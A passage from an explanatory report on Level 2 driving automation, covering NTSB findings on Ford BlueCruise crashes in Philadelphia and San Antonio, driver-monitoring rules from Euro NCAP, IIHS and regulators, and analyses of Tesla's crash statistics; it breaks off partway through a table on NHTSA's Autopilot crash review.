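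Her speed also gave her less time to respond. The clear line of sight to the Elantra was about 524 feet (160 metres), which a car covers in 5.0 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The difference is larger once braking is included. At 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, a car needs 72 metres to stop from 71 mph but only 29 from 45 mph. A driver at 71 mph would therefore have had to begin braking within 2.8 seconds of the Elantra coming into view, while a driver at 45 mph could have waited 6.5 seconds. A slow, intoxicated response of 4 seconds would have been enough at the speed limit, but at 71 mph the car would have hit the Elantra at more than 50 mph.

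The NTSB concluded that the driver had enough opportunity to see the hazard and act, even at the speed she was driving. It found that the probable cause was her failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by the phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It also cited her speed and Ford's failure to tie the automation to the speed limit as contributing factors.

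According to the first row of the table, the driver was already doing 77 mph and looking away from the road nearly two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was not engaged. Overreliance on automation may have led her to look away for longer, but the data do not show that it started the behaviour.

### What the NTSB wanted changed

After the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes, the NTSB said BlueCruise should not have let drivers use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced speed limits or switch off emergency braking. It also said Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control should not have been optional, and that drivers should not have been able to set it to run up to 20 mph over the posted limit.

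The full 20 mph tolerance is large enough to have made the function useless in Philadelphia. Added to the map's outdated 55 mph limit, it would have allowed 75 mph, which is faster than the Ford was going. Ford designed the software to prefer the camera's reading of road signs over the map, and a reading of 45 mph would have lowered the maximum to 65 mph with the same tolerance. The car would have slowed to 45 mph only if the camera had read the sign and the driver had chosen no tolerance.

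In April 2026 the NTSB asked Ford to require that emergency braking be on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to use speed tolerances that suit the system's capabilities and the complexity of the road. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include top speeds for Level 2 systems, based on what the systems can handle. For example, a system that cannot reliably detect a stopped car at night at 70 mph would not run at that speed at night.

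These recommendations are narrower than the list of faults. The request to Ford covers only new vehicles, although hundreds of thousands of cars with BlueCruise are already on the road. It also does not explicitly ask Ford to make hands-free mode unavailable in work zones. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, and in the nine years since the Williston report, not all of its advice has been followed.

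A carmaker can't correct misuse it doesn't hear about. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The car had tried to place an automatic emergency call, but the call's data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars with Level 2 systems to notify their makers of serious crashes.

### Fog, glare and dust

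Restrictions on road type are fairly easy to enforce, because a digital map can establish where the car is. Restrictions on visibility are harder to enforce, because the car has to estimate visibility with the same sensors that fog or low sun is degrading. If the estimate is wrong, the result is a silent failure.

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and to warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Full Self-Driving could do this. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal, by March 2026. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately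 before impact. In some crashes identified through Tesla's answers to the agency, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning this late is of little use to the driver. If dust cuts visibility to 80 metres, a car at 65 mph covers that distance in 2.75 seconds. This is almost exactly the average takeover time in the Zhang meta-analysis, so the average driver would begin to brake at about the moment of impact.

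Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than it knows of, because Tesla described gaps in how it labels its internal data.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). It covers 3.2 million cars, according to the Associated Press.

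In its July letter to Tesla, the agency said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asked Tesla to explain public statements about the system. In one, Elon Musk responded to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, the company posted that the system could drive in whiteout conditions. An owner who believes these posts has no reason to think that using the system in fog is misuse.

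Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but six days before the deadline NHTSA gave the company more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of early December, NHTSA appears to have announced neither a recall nor the end of the inquiry.

The inquiry so far gives good reason to think that drivers cannot count on a warning when visibility is poor. It does not show that Full Self-Driving is worse than a human driver in those conditions. Nine crashes is a small number for millions of cars, and people driving by hand also crash in fog and glare.

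### Drunk, drowsy and older drivers

The driver's condition can also fall outside what the designers assumed. Wiedemann and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, gave 36 people a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood concentration of 0.05 or 0.08 percent, then tested them in a simulator. At 0.08 percent, drivers needed longer to take over and controlled speed and steering less well. The effects at 0.05 percent were weaker and less consistent. All of these drivers received a takeover request, whereas a drunk driver at Level 2 may have to notice the problem without one.

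Tiredness is a harder problem, because automation can cause it as well as expose it. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, compared automated and manual driving among 60 people in a simulator. With automation on and nothing else to do, drivers' faces showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then after about 40 minutes. Several people in the automated group closed their eyes for long periods. A driver who is fit to supervise the car at the start of a trip may therefore be too tired to do so half an hour later.

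The evidence that older drivers are a special risk is much weaker. The takeover experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether age slows the response, and in Körber's experiment older drivers braked harder and kept a greater distance from hazards. People who volunteer for simulator studies are probably healthier than average for their age, so these results may not apply to drivers with poor night vision or early dementia.

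Some people think impaired drivers are the ones who need automation most. Tesla has argued, in an image it posted, that a computer should make all driving decisions because it never gets sleepy. The argument has some merit, because a drowsy driver's typical mistake is to drift out of the lane, and lane centring prevents much of that. The Philadelphia driver was speeding and looking away from the road before she engaged BlueCruise, so she might not have got home safely without it.

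A Level 2 system takes over the steering and so removes the driver's frequent small errors, but it relies on the driver to catch its own rare, serious failures, which can happen without warning. Someone drunk or half asleep is especially likely to miss them. Whether the system makes such a driver safer overall depends on how often it fails, and none of the experiments described here compared impaired drivers with and without Level 2 automation over enough driving to find out.

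The answer also depends on whether people take trips they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that automation cut the risk of a crash on a drunk trip by 40 percent. Drunk trips would then have to increase by two-thirds to bring the number of crashes back to its earlier level. That would be a big increase, but someone who drives when they might have called a taxi still goes from no risk as a driver to a substantial one. A nurse who becomes sleepy while driving home from a night shift is already on the road, so any help from automation lowers her risk without adding a trip.

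Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings can help both of them without encouraging either to leave the driving to the car. The NTSB has repeated its call for every new car to have equipment that detects an alcohol-impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA has missed the legal deadline for a rule on such technology. If the car detects impairment only once it is moving, it would be safer for it to slow down and stop out of the traffic, much as a Level 3 car should when nobody responds to a takeover request. Switching the automation off would be the worst response, because a drunk driver would then have to do all the driving at motorway speed.

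## How cars check whether the driver is attending

A car can slow down for a drunk, sleeping or distracted driver only if its sensors detect some sign of the problem. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to detect such signs and issue alerts. Most Level 2 cars measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, the direction of the driver's gaze, or both. Carmakers treat these signals as evidence of attention, which no sensor in a car measures directly.

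### Hands on the wheel

A torque sensor in the steering measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. A hand resting on the rim usually adds a small force, even while the car is steering. The software infers from this force that a hand is on the wheel, and the carmaker infers from the hand that the driver is watching the road and ready to steer.

On a straight road, a relaxed hand may put almost no force on the steering wheel, so an attentive driver can get an alert. A driver who holds the wheel while reading a message may get none, which is the more dangerous error. The NTSB has asked six carmakers that relied on steering torque alone to find a more effective method. By March 2026 it considered five of the six responses acceptable.

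### Eyes on the road

A camera gives more direct evidence. In the Mustang Mach-E, it sits on the steering column and films the driver's face. The software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and matches that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or a footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen, and runs a timer while they look anywhere else.

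The table shows what follows in a Mach-E if the driver keeps looking away, according to the NTSB.

| Stage | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds off the road | Shows a message, and adds a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
| 8 seconds, if the first alert was only a message | Shows a message and sounds a chime |
| Still no response | Sounds a continuous alert and adds one the driver can feel |
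| No response to any alert | Brakes to about 6 mph if the lane is clear and its lines are visible, or to a standstill if the lines are not visible |

Tracking the eyes is harder than tracking the head. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move and the head hardly does. Software that tracks only the head will miss a driver's glance at a central screen if it is a lizard movement.

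Tiredness is even harder to detect, and automation removes one of the best clues to it. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* describes the first system in a production car, from Volvo, which used a forward-facing camera to look for changes in the car's position in its lane. A drowsy driver lets the car wander, but lane centring prevents this. Ford's drowsiness detector relies on variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering by hand, and the Mach-E's camera does not make up for this.

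Neither signal shows what the driver has understood. A driver can look at a stopped car and assume that the automation will brake for it, as many did in the Volvo test-track experiment. A camera cannot distinguish that driver from one who is about to brake.

### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph on a straight, dry, lit road with a 70 mph limit, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The Ford's driver had owned the car since it was new. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. The central screen would have displayed those directions.

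The monitoring system recorded where he looked during the last five seconds, in which the car covered 167 metres.

| Time before impact | Looking at | Duration | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
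| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The software alerted drivers only after they had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer. It therefore rated the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

Each glance was shorter than the 2 seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum in its guidelines for built-in screens. But between glances he looked at the road for only 1 second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (An earlier passage in the NTSB's report gives the total as 0.4 seconds or less.) Viewers in the dashcam experiment often missed hazards in clips about that long, even with nothing else to do, and the San Antonio driver also had to switch between a map and the road at night.

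A picture the car's camera took 2 seconds before impact shows the driver upright and facing forward, with his head turned slightly to the right. One eye appears closed and the other partly open. He was looking at the screen at that moment, according to the gaze record.

The driver did respond to prompts. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice told him to put his hands on the wheel as it left hands-free mode, and both times the sensor registered force within 2 seconds. The car also alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He must have looked up after the second alert, because the car did not escalate its warnings, but he was looking at the screen again within 3 seconds of that alert.

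According to the television station KVIA, Ford's spokesperson pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The monitoring did work as Ford had designed it, but the NTSB criticized the design.

### The same drive under Euro NCAP's rule

Palao explains in a conference paper that Euro NCAP started with the single long glance, whose link with crash risk researchers understand best. But splitting attention between the road and another task also raises the risk at some point. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021) therefore gives an example of a suitable rule for repeated short glances. A driver counts as distracted after looking away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for at least 2 seconds.

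The driver's last three looks at the road were all well under 2 seconds, so this rule would have added his glances at the screen together. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, adding the 4 seconds in the table to the two glances that triggered the alerts, which lasted 5 or 8 seconds each. That is slightly too high for a strict 30-second count, because the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash and most of the glance that triggered it fell before the 30 seconds began. Counting only the time that certainly fell within the last 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the threshold.

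However, the rule might not have produced a warning in time. No published recording shows where he looked in the 13 to 16 seconds between the two long glances. If he watched the road for 2 continuous seconds in that time, the count would have restarted, and a new alert would have come in the final seconds or not at all. Otherwise, the count would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, when the Honda was still about 270 metres away.

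In that case, he would have received an alert at about the same time under either rule. But Ford's system treated him as attentive as soon as he glanced up, while under Euro NCAP's example he would have remained classified as distracted until he watched the road for 2 seconds. The 2021 protocol rewards cars that respond to this classification by giving collision warnings earlier or braking lightly until the driver's attention returns. Earlier collision warnings would not have helped in San Antonio unless the sensors had detected the Honda, but light braking would have slowed the car and might have made him look up.

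The July 2026 protocol keeps the threshold of 10 seconds within 30 but no longer specifies 2 seconds for the reset. Instead, the driver has to look at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully, and carmakers may propose other ways of detecting repeated glances. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares its own reset time, and the laboratory tests the car with shorter looks at the road. Engineers can therefore adapt the rule to the traffic, but the protection then depends on a reset time that the buyer is unlikely to see.

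The NTSB also found that the camera could record attention to an object in the driver's line of sight as attention to the road, a weakness that a longer count would not have helped with. Investigators confirmed this with a volunteer in a similar Mach-E, and it probably happened in Philadelphia. Euro NCAP now awards points for detecting some phone use of this kind.

### How well the safeguards perform

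Two and a half weeks after the San Antonio crash, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The acceptable system was Teammate in the Lexus LS. Both versions of Ford's system in the Mach-E were rated poor.

IIHS wants alerts to follow a timetable once a driver stops watching the road or is no longer ready to steer.

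| Deadline | What the car should have done | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Given two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message | 313 m |
| 20 seconds | Added a third kind, or begun an emergency slowdown | 626 m |
| 35 seconds | Begun to slow down in any case | 1,095 m |

After a slowdown, the car should also call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the trip. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the emergency requirements. Lexus's Teammate gave a sound and a message after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16 seconds. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action if the driver ignored repeated warnings.

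Ford's systems met every requirement for alert timing and very nearly met those for detecting inattention. They scored poorly overall partly because the ratings cover much more than monitoring, such as whether the automation works with emergency braking switched off. The IIHS driver looked away continuously, which a simple timer detects well, whereas the San Antonio driver kept looking back at the road. A car can therefore do well in a test of long lapses and still fail to detect a driver who is dividing his attention.

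The timetable also allows a driver to travel 313 metres before the car has given both alerts. The timetable limits how long a lapse lasts, which is valuable if the driver has fallen asleep, but it cannot protect a driver who comes upon a stopped car 3 seconds into a lapse.

IIHS expected rapid improvement because every category had at least one system that did well and some fixes needed only new software. The ratings appear to have had less follow-up than that suggests, and IIHS's news from late July to early December 2026 included no new safeguard ratings. Kelley Blue Book reports that the institute plans to require driver attention monitoring for its safety awards. For now, an award does not show that IIHS approves of a car's monitoring. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* describes the 2026 requirements for avoiding frontal crashes, and the redesigned Tesla Model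 Y qualified for the higher award.

This evidence does not show how many crashes monitoring prevents. Untrained drivers in DeGuzman's simulator took long glances away from the road despite an attention monitor, and Mueller's drivers adapted to Tesla's reminders. Too few drivers in Mueller's study were locked out to show whether a lockout changes drivers' later habits. To find out, researchers would have to give similar drivers the same car with different alert timings and lockout rules, and follow them for months.

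Crash records are a poor way to judge whether monitoring reduces distraction. An August 2026 study from IIHS found that police usually fail to note when drivers were talking, texting or fiddling with their phones. In Britain, police recorded distraction as a factor in 6.4 percent of fatal collisions, which TRL considers almost certainly an underestimate. If monitoring cut distraction by a quarter, the drop might not appear in these records.

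### Tesla's recall and later changes

The Tesla systems in the IIHS tests ran software from before the recall of December 2023, the company's biggest change to its safeguards. The recall followed a two-year investigation by NHTSA, and Tesla issued it because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The software update added checks away from controlled-access highways, made the visual alerts more prominent, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

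NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after concluding that Autopilot combined a weak check on driver attention with few restrictions on use. At the same time, it opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update were still crashing, and the agency's early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy was also optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency had not announced a conclusion to the follow-up inquiry by late 2025.

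Tesla has since relaxed some checks. In mid-2024 it stopped requiring force on the steering wheel in Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as long as the cabin camera detected that the driver was watching the road. This change is defensible because gaze is better evidence of attention than force on the wheel, although a driver whose hands are in their lap needs longer to start steering. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that the latest version would allow texting while driving, depending on the surrounding traffic. This is much harder to defend for a Level 2 system, because a driver who is reading a text cannot catch a silent failure, and the surrounding traffic does not predict when one will occur.

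### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

Europe regulates driver monitoring most heavily. Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have a distraction warning based on the driver's gaze, and in July 2026 it extended the requirement to all new cars. The warning must work in both manual driving and partial automation. At 50 km/h or more, it must come after the driver has looked down and away from the road for about 3.5 seconds, compared with 5 seconds in the Mach-E.

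UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with Level 2 systems to check whether the driver's hands and eyes are engaged, escalate warnings if they are not, and stop if the driver does not respond. It also provides for locking drivers out of the system if they repeatedly stop paying attention. Euro NCAP's protocol adds commercial pressure, because carmakers have to go beyond the legal minimum to get a top rating.

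In April 2025, soon after the crash near Tongling, China's industry ministry told carmakers that drivers must not be able to switch off monitoring, and that a car should slow down or pull over if the driver's hands had been off the wheel for more than a minute. A draft of the mandatory Level 2 standard, published that September, also called for cars to detect when drivers took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and to temporarily block the system for drivers who kept ignoring warnings.

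The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together, and asked NHTSA to make it compulsory. In 2022 NHTSA put monitoring on its rating programme's ten-year plan for emerging technologies. The NTSB objected that such systems "are far from novel technologies". SAE showed little interest in developing the standard, according to NHTSA, which told investigators in 2025 that it had enough expertise to do the work alone. NHTSA presented the first results of its research in November 2025.

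Private organisations do some of the regulator's work. IIHS and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, both rate Level 2 systems, but their assessments of some of the same cars differ. A carmaker in the United States can therefore choose which test to design for, or ignore both. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argued that NHTSA needs to do more to set standards, as Fortune (2024) reported.

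In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that warns about accumulated short glances, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and alerts drivers often enough to minimize the time they spend looking away from the road. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

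### Will drivers switch it off?

Carmakers reasonably worry that if stricter monitoring triggers a warning whenever a driver checks a mirror, the driver will ignore the warnings or turn the system off. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) argues that cars with less precise gaze tracking will have to apply the same 3-second limit to driving-related glances as to other distractions, and so will annoy drivers more often. Seeing Machines sells gaze tracking, so it has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

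False alerts should be rare in a good system. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests a rate of 0.05 false alerts an hour each for long glances, repeated short glances and phone use. Someone who drives an hour a day would get about one a week in total. The suggested detection rates for these behaviours are 60 to 80 percent, so a system at this level would miss at least one distracted driver in five. For drowsiness, the guidance suggests detecting only 40 percent of cases, with ten times as many false alerts. These figures are indicative, not pass marks, but they give an idea of what the engineers think is achievable.

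Most of the annoyance probably comes from correct alerts, which better sensors will not make less annoying. Drivers in Mueller's study got a reminder about every 3 miles, or roughly 19 an hour at 60 mph, usually because their hands were off the wheel.

Euro NCAP has tried several compromises. A car can score full points for glances at mirrors and instruments without warning the driver, but only if both its forward support (collision warning or emergency braking) and its lane support become more sensitive while the driver looks away. Forward support earns four-fifths of those points and lane support the rest. Drivers may be able to silence distraction warnings after the first one of a trip if the car keeps these interventions. The monitoring must be on at the start of every journey, and a single quick push of a button must not be enough to switch it off. Testers also drive each car on public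 roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points for a feature that drivers would seriously object to.

When alerts annoy a driver, it matters most which system the driver can turn off. A driver who turns off lane centring goes back to steering by hand, which is no great loss if the driver would otherwise have supervised it inattentively. It is much worse if the driver silences the monitoring and keeps the automation, which carmakers can prevent by making the automation depend on the monitoring. Even then, a driver determined to use a phone may do so while driving by hand, without lane centring to keep the car in its lane. The EU's requirement to monitor manual driving too is a sensible response to that risk.

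### Keeping the driver steering

A car that gives its driver something to do may need fewer alerts. The NTSB favours designs in which the driver and the automation share the steering. The driver can adjust the car's position in the lane with a light push on the wheel, and lane centring stays on. As a result, the car holds its lane less precisely, which drivers can feel, and this discourages them from relying on the system too much. Research that the NTSB cites found that shared steering improved drivers' engagement.

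IIHS also gives credit to systems that keep lane centring on when the driver steers. If steering switches off the automation every time, drivers soon learn to keep their hands off the wheel. In the IIHS tests, only Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off lane centring when the driver steered. IIHS also wants drivers to start or confirm every lane change. After a stop, it wants cruise control to pull away by itself only if the driver is looking at the road and the stop has lasted no more than 2 minutes.

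Such designs give up some of the comfort that carmakers are selling, and they mainly help with hands-on systems. BlueCruise allowed shared steering even in its hands-free mode, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel. The Volvo experiment also showed that a hand on the wheel is not enough by itself.

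## Whether partial automation makes driving safer

A driver who supervises automation badly could still be safer than one who drives by hand, if the automation prevents more crashes than the inattention causes. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same cars and drivers, on the same roads and in the same conditions, with partial automation on and off. No published crash study appears to have done this. Existing studies compare different cars, drivers or roads and try to adjust for the differences.

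The answer also depends on whether the comparison is between miles driven with the system on and off, or between cars with and without the system. If a system halved the crash rate while it was on, but owners used it for a tenth of their miles, it would prevent only about 5 percent of their crashes.

### The benefit of emergency braking

Almost every car with a Level 2 system also has automatic emergency braking, which does prevent crashes. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, forward collision warning with automatic braking halves rear-end crashes, and the warning alone cuts them by 27 percent. Lane departure prevention, which briefly steers a car back when it starts to leave its lane, has a smaller effect, reducing relevant crashes by 7 to 12 percent in American studies.

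Newer evidence from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, supports the same conclusion. According to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), the institute used insurance claims to compare six bundles of safety features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, and found that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the features. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that the reduction in claims reached 39 percent.

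A fair test of partial automation has to use cars with features such as emergency braking as the baseline. Otherwise, the automation gets credit for preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented.

### Insurance claims and police reports

In 2021, HLDI compared insurance claims for cars with and without two early Level 2 systems, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without it, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with emergency braking had 13 percent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Adding lane centring made no difference. The apparent benefit of BMW's cruise control is doubtful, because cars with it also had a better version of emergency braking.

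Insurance claims data are a crude measure of whether partial automation makes driving safer. IIHS notes that they do not show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on, so low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on motorways.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that hidden benefit in police reports from 17 US states. The study covered the same Nissan and BMW models and counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, on motorways and similar roads. It adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

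Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a partial automation system, had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 25 percent fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone. Both results were on the edge of statistical significance. But the differences were even larger, at 43 and 31 percent, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system and it could hardly have prevented so many crashes. Cicchino suggests that buyers of the optional system may have driven differently or had better headlights, since the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark.

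BMWs with partial automation had 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 32 percent fewer to 17 percent more. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and that it should be considered a convenience feature until there is.

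That conclusion is fair, but the study could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. Nobody knew how often the owners used their systems. In a field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used it for 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. If BMW owners used theirs for 15 percent, a system that halved lane-departure crashes while it was on would have reduced the total by 7.5 percent, and one that doubled them would have raised it by 15 percent. Both changes fall within the study's confidence interval.

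A study of General Motors' Super Cruise has the same limitation. Leslie and colleagues compared equipped and unequipped cars on motorways in 2022 and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. In a separate study of owners' data, 28 percent of the cars with Super Cruise had never been driven with it on.

### How the choice of road can create a benefit

Studies that count miles driven with the automation on avoid this dilution, but drivers mostly use automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. In 2021, interstates accounted for 26 percent of miles driven in the United States but only 10 percent of crashes.

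In this invented example, automation has no effect on crash rates. Cars crash 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and 0.8 times on other roads, whether or not automation is on.

| | Motorway miles | Other miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 90 million | 10 million | 18 + 8 = 26 | 0.26 |
| Driving by hand | 40 million | 60 million | 8 + 48 = 56 | 0.56 |

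The overall crash rate is 54 percent lower with automation, even though automation is no safer than manual driving on either type of road. If automation made every mile 10 percent more dangerous, its overall crash rate would be 0.29, still about half the manual rate.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla publishes far more crash data than other carmakers. It counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and Canada had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which makes the system look eight times safer.

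Factors other than automation account for much of that gap. Tesla based the national average on crashes in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. Two US senators object, in a letter to NHTSA that draws on a Reuters investigation, that this category includes many crashes too mild to set off an airbag (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses the company's report as "marketing puffery". Tesla acknowledges that its estimate has limitations, but points out that some may understate the gap, because many crashes are never reported to the police.

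Tesla considers a comparison within its own fleet more valid, and it is right. Its *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, gives miles and collisions by type of road for North America from January to October 2025. Full Self-Driving covered 63 percent of its miles on highways, compared with 46 percent for Teslas driven by hand. To separate the effect of road type from other factors, the third row of the table applies the manual crash rate for each type of road to the miles that Full Self-Driving covered there.

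| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Average American vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 0.66 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with emergency braking and similar features | 1.97 million |
| The same, on the mix of roads where owners used Full Self-Driving | 2.54 million |
| Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.01 million |

A Tesla driven by hand already does three times better than the national average, and the mix of roads accounts for another factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of about two is much smaller than the headline figure but still large. Major collisions are less frequent on every type of road, from 40 percent fewer on local streets to 69 percent fewer on main roads other than highways.

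Tesla states that it could not adjust for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. If a driver switches the system off in heavy rain, some of the most dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. The Full Self-Driving figures also come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group appears to include older cars.

Drivers differ too. In Cicchino's Nissan data, drivers under 25 had about 2.5 times the rear-end crash rate of those aged 25 to 64. If drivers under 25 drove a tenth of the manual miles and none of the automated ones, they would raise the manual crash rate by about 15 percent, so age alone probably does not explain a twofold difference. But four separate differences of about 19 percent each would multiply to produce one, and weather, darkness, alcohol and the age of the car could all contribute.

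Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on in the five seconds before it. The senators prefer the 30 seconds that NHTSA uses, because a driver may take over when the car is already in danger. The longer window would include more of these cases, but also some crashes that the driver alone caused. The senators also object that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. The missing reports probably matter less for comparisons within Tesla's fleet, because the equipment can be destroyed however the car was being driven.

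An earlier revision of Tesla's crash figures is a reason to want outside checks. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined changes that Tesla made in January 2023 to several years of published figures. Tesla had previously given separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, which include emergency braking. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with these features and 102.2 without them. The revised report gave a single manual rate of 101.6. If the original rates were right, this average implies that the safety features were active for only about 1 percent of manual miles, even though emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive.

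The change matters because Autopilot, with a revised rate of 21.6 for that quarter, looks nearly five times safer than manual driving under the new baseline, but only 2.3 times safer than manual driving with safety features under the old rate. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, but could not determine which was right. In a separate analysis that Cicchino summarises, Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

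The 2025 data have had more scrutiny. Tesla describes a months-long audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to check for duplicate collisions and miscategorized ones. Even if the audit corrected the counts, it could not make the two groups of miles comparable.

Results from Europe are also favourable. EVWire (2026) reports that Full Self-Driving had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles in five countries between April and July 2026. Teslas driven manually had 88 in 266.8 million, and at that rate would have had eight or nine in 26.0 million. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but early users of a newly approved system may be unusually careful. zecar notes that Tesla counted both groups only from the date each country approved the system, and advises caution until someone outside the company verifies the figures.

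### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

Crash rates cannot show what went wrong in individual crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. NHTSA excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was irrelevant, or the evidence was inconclusive.

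In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators examined 143 of these in detail, and in 109 they could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
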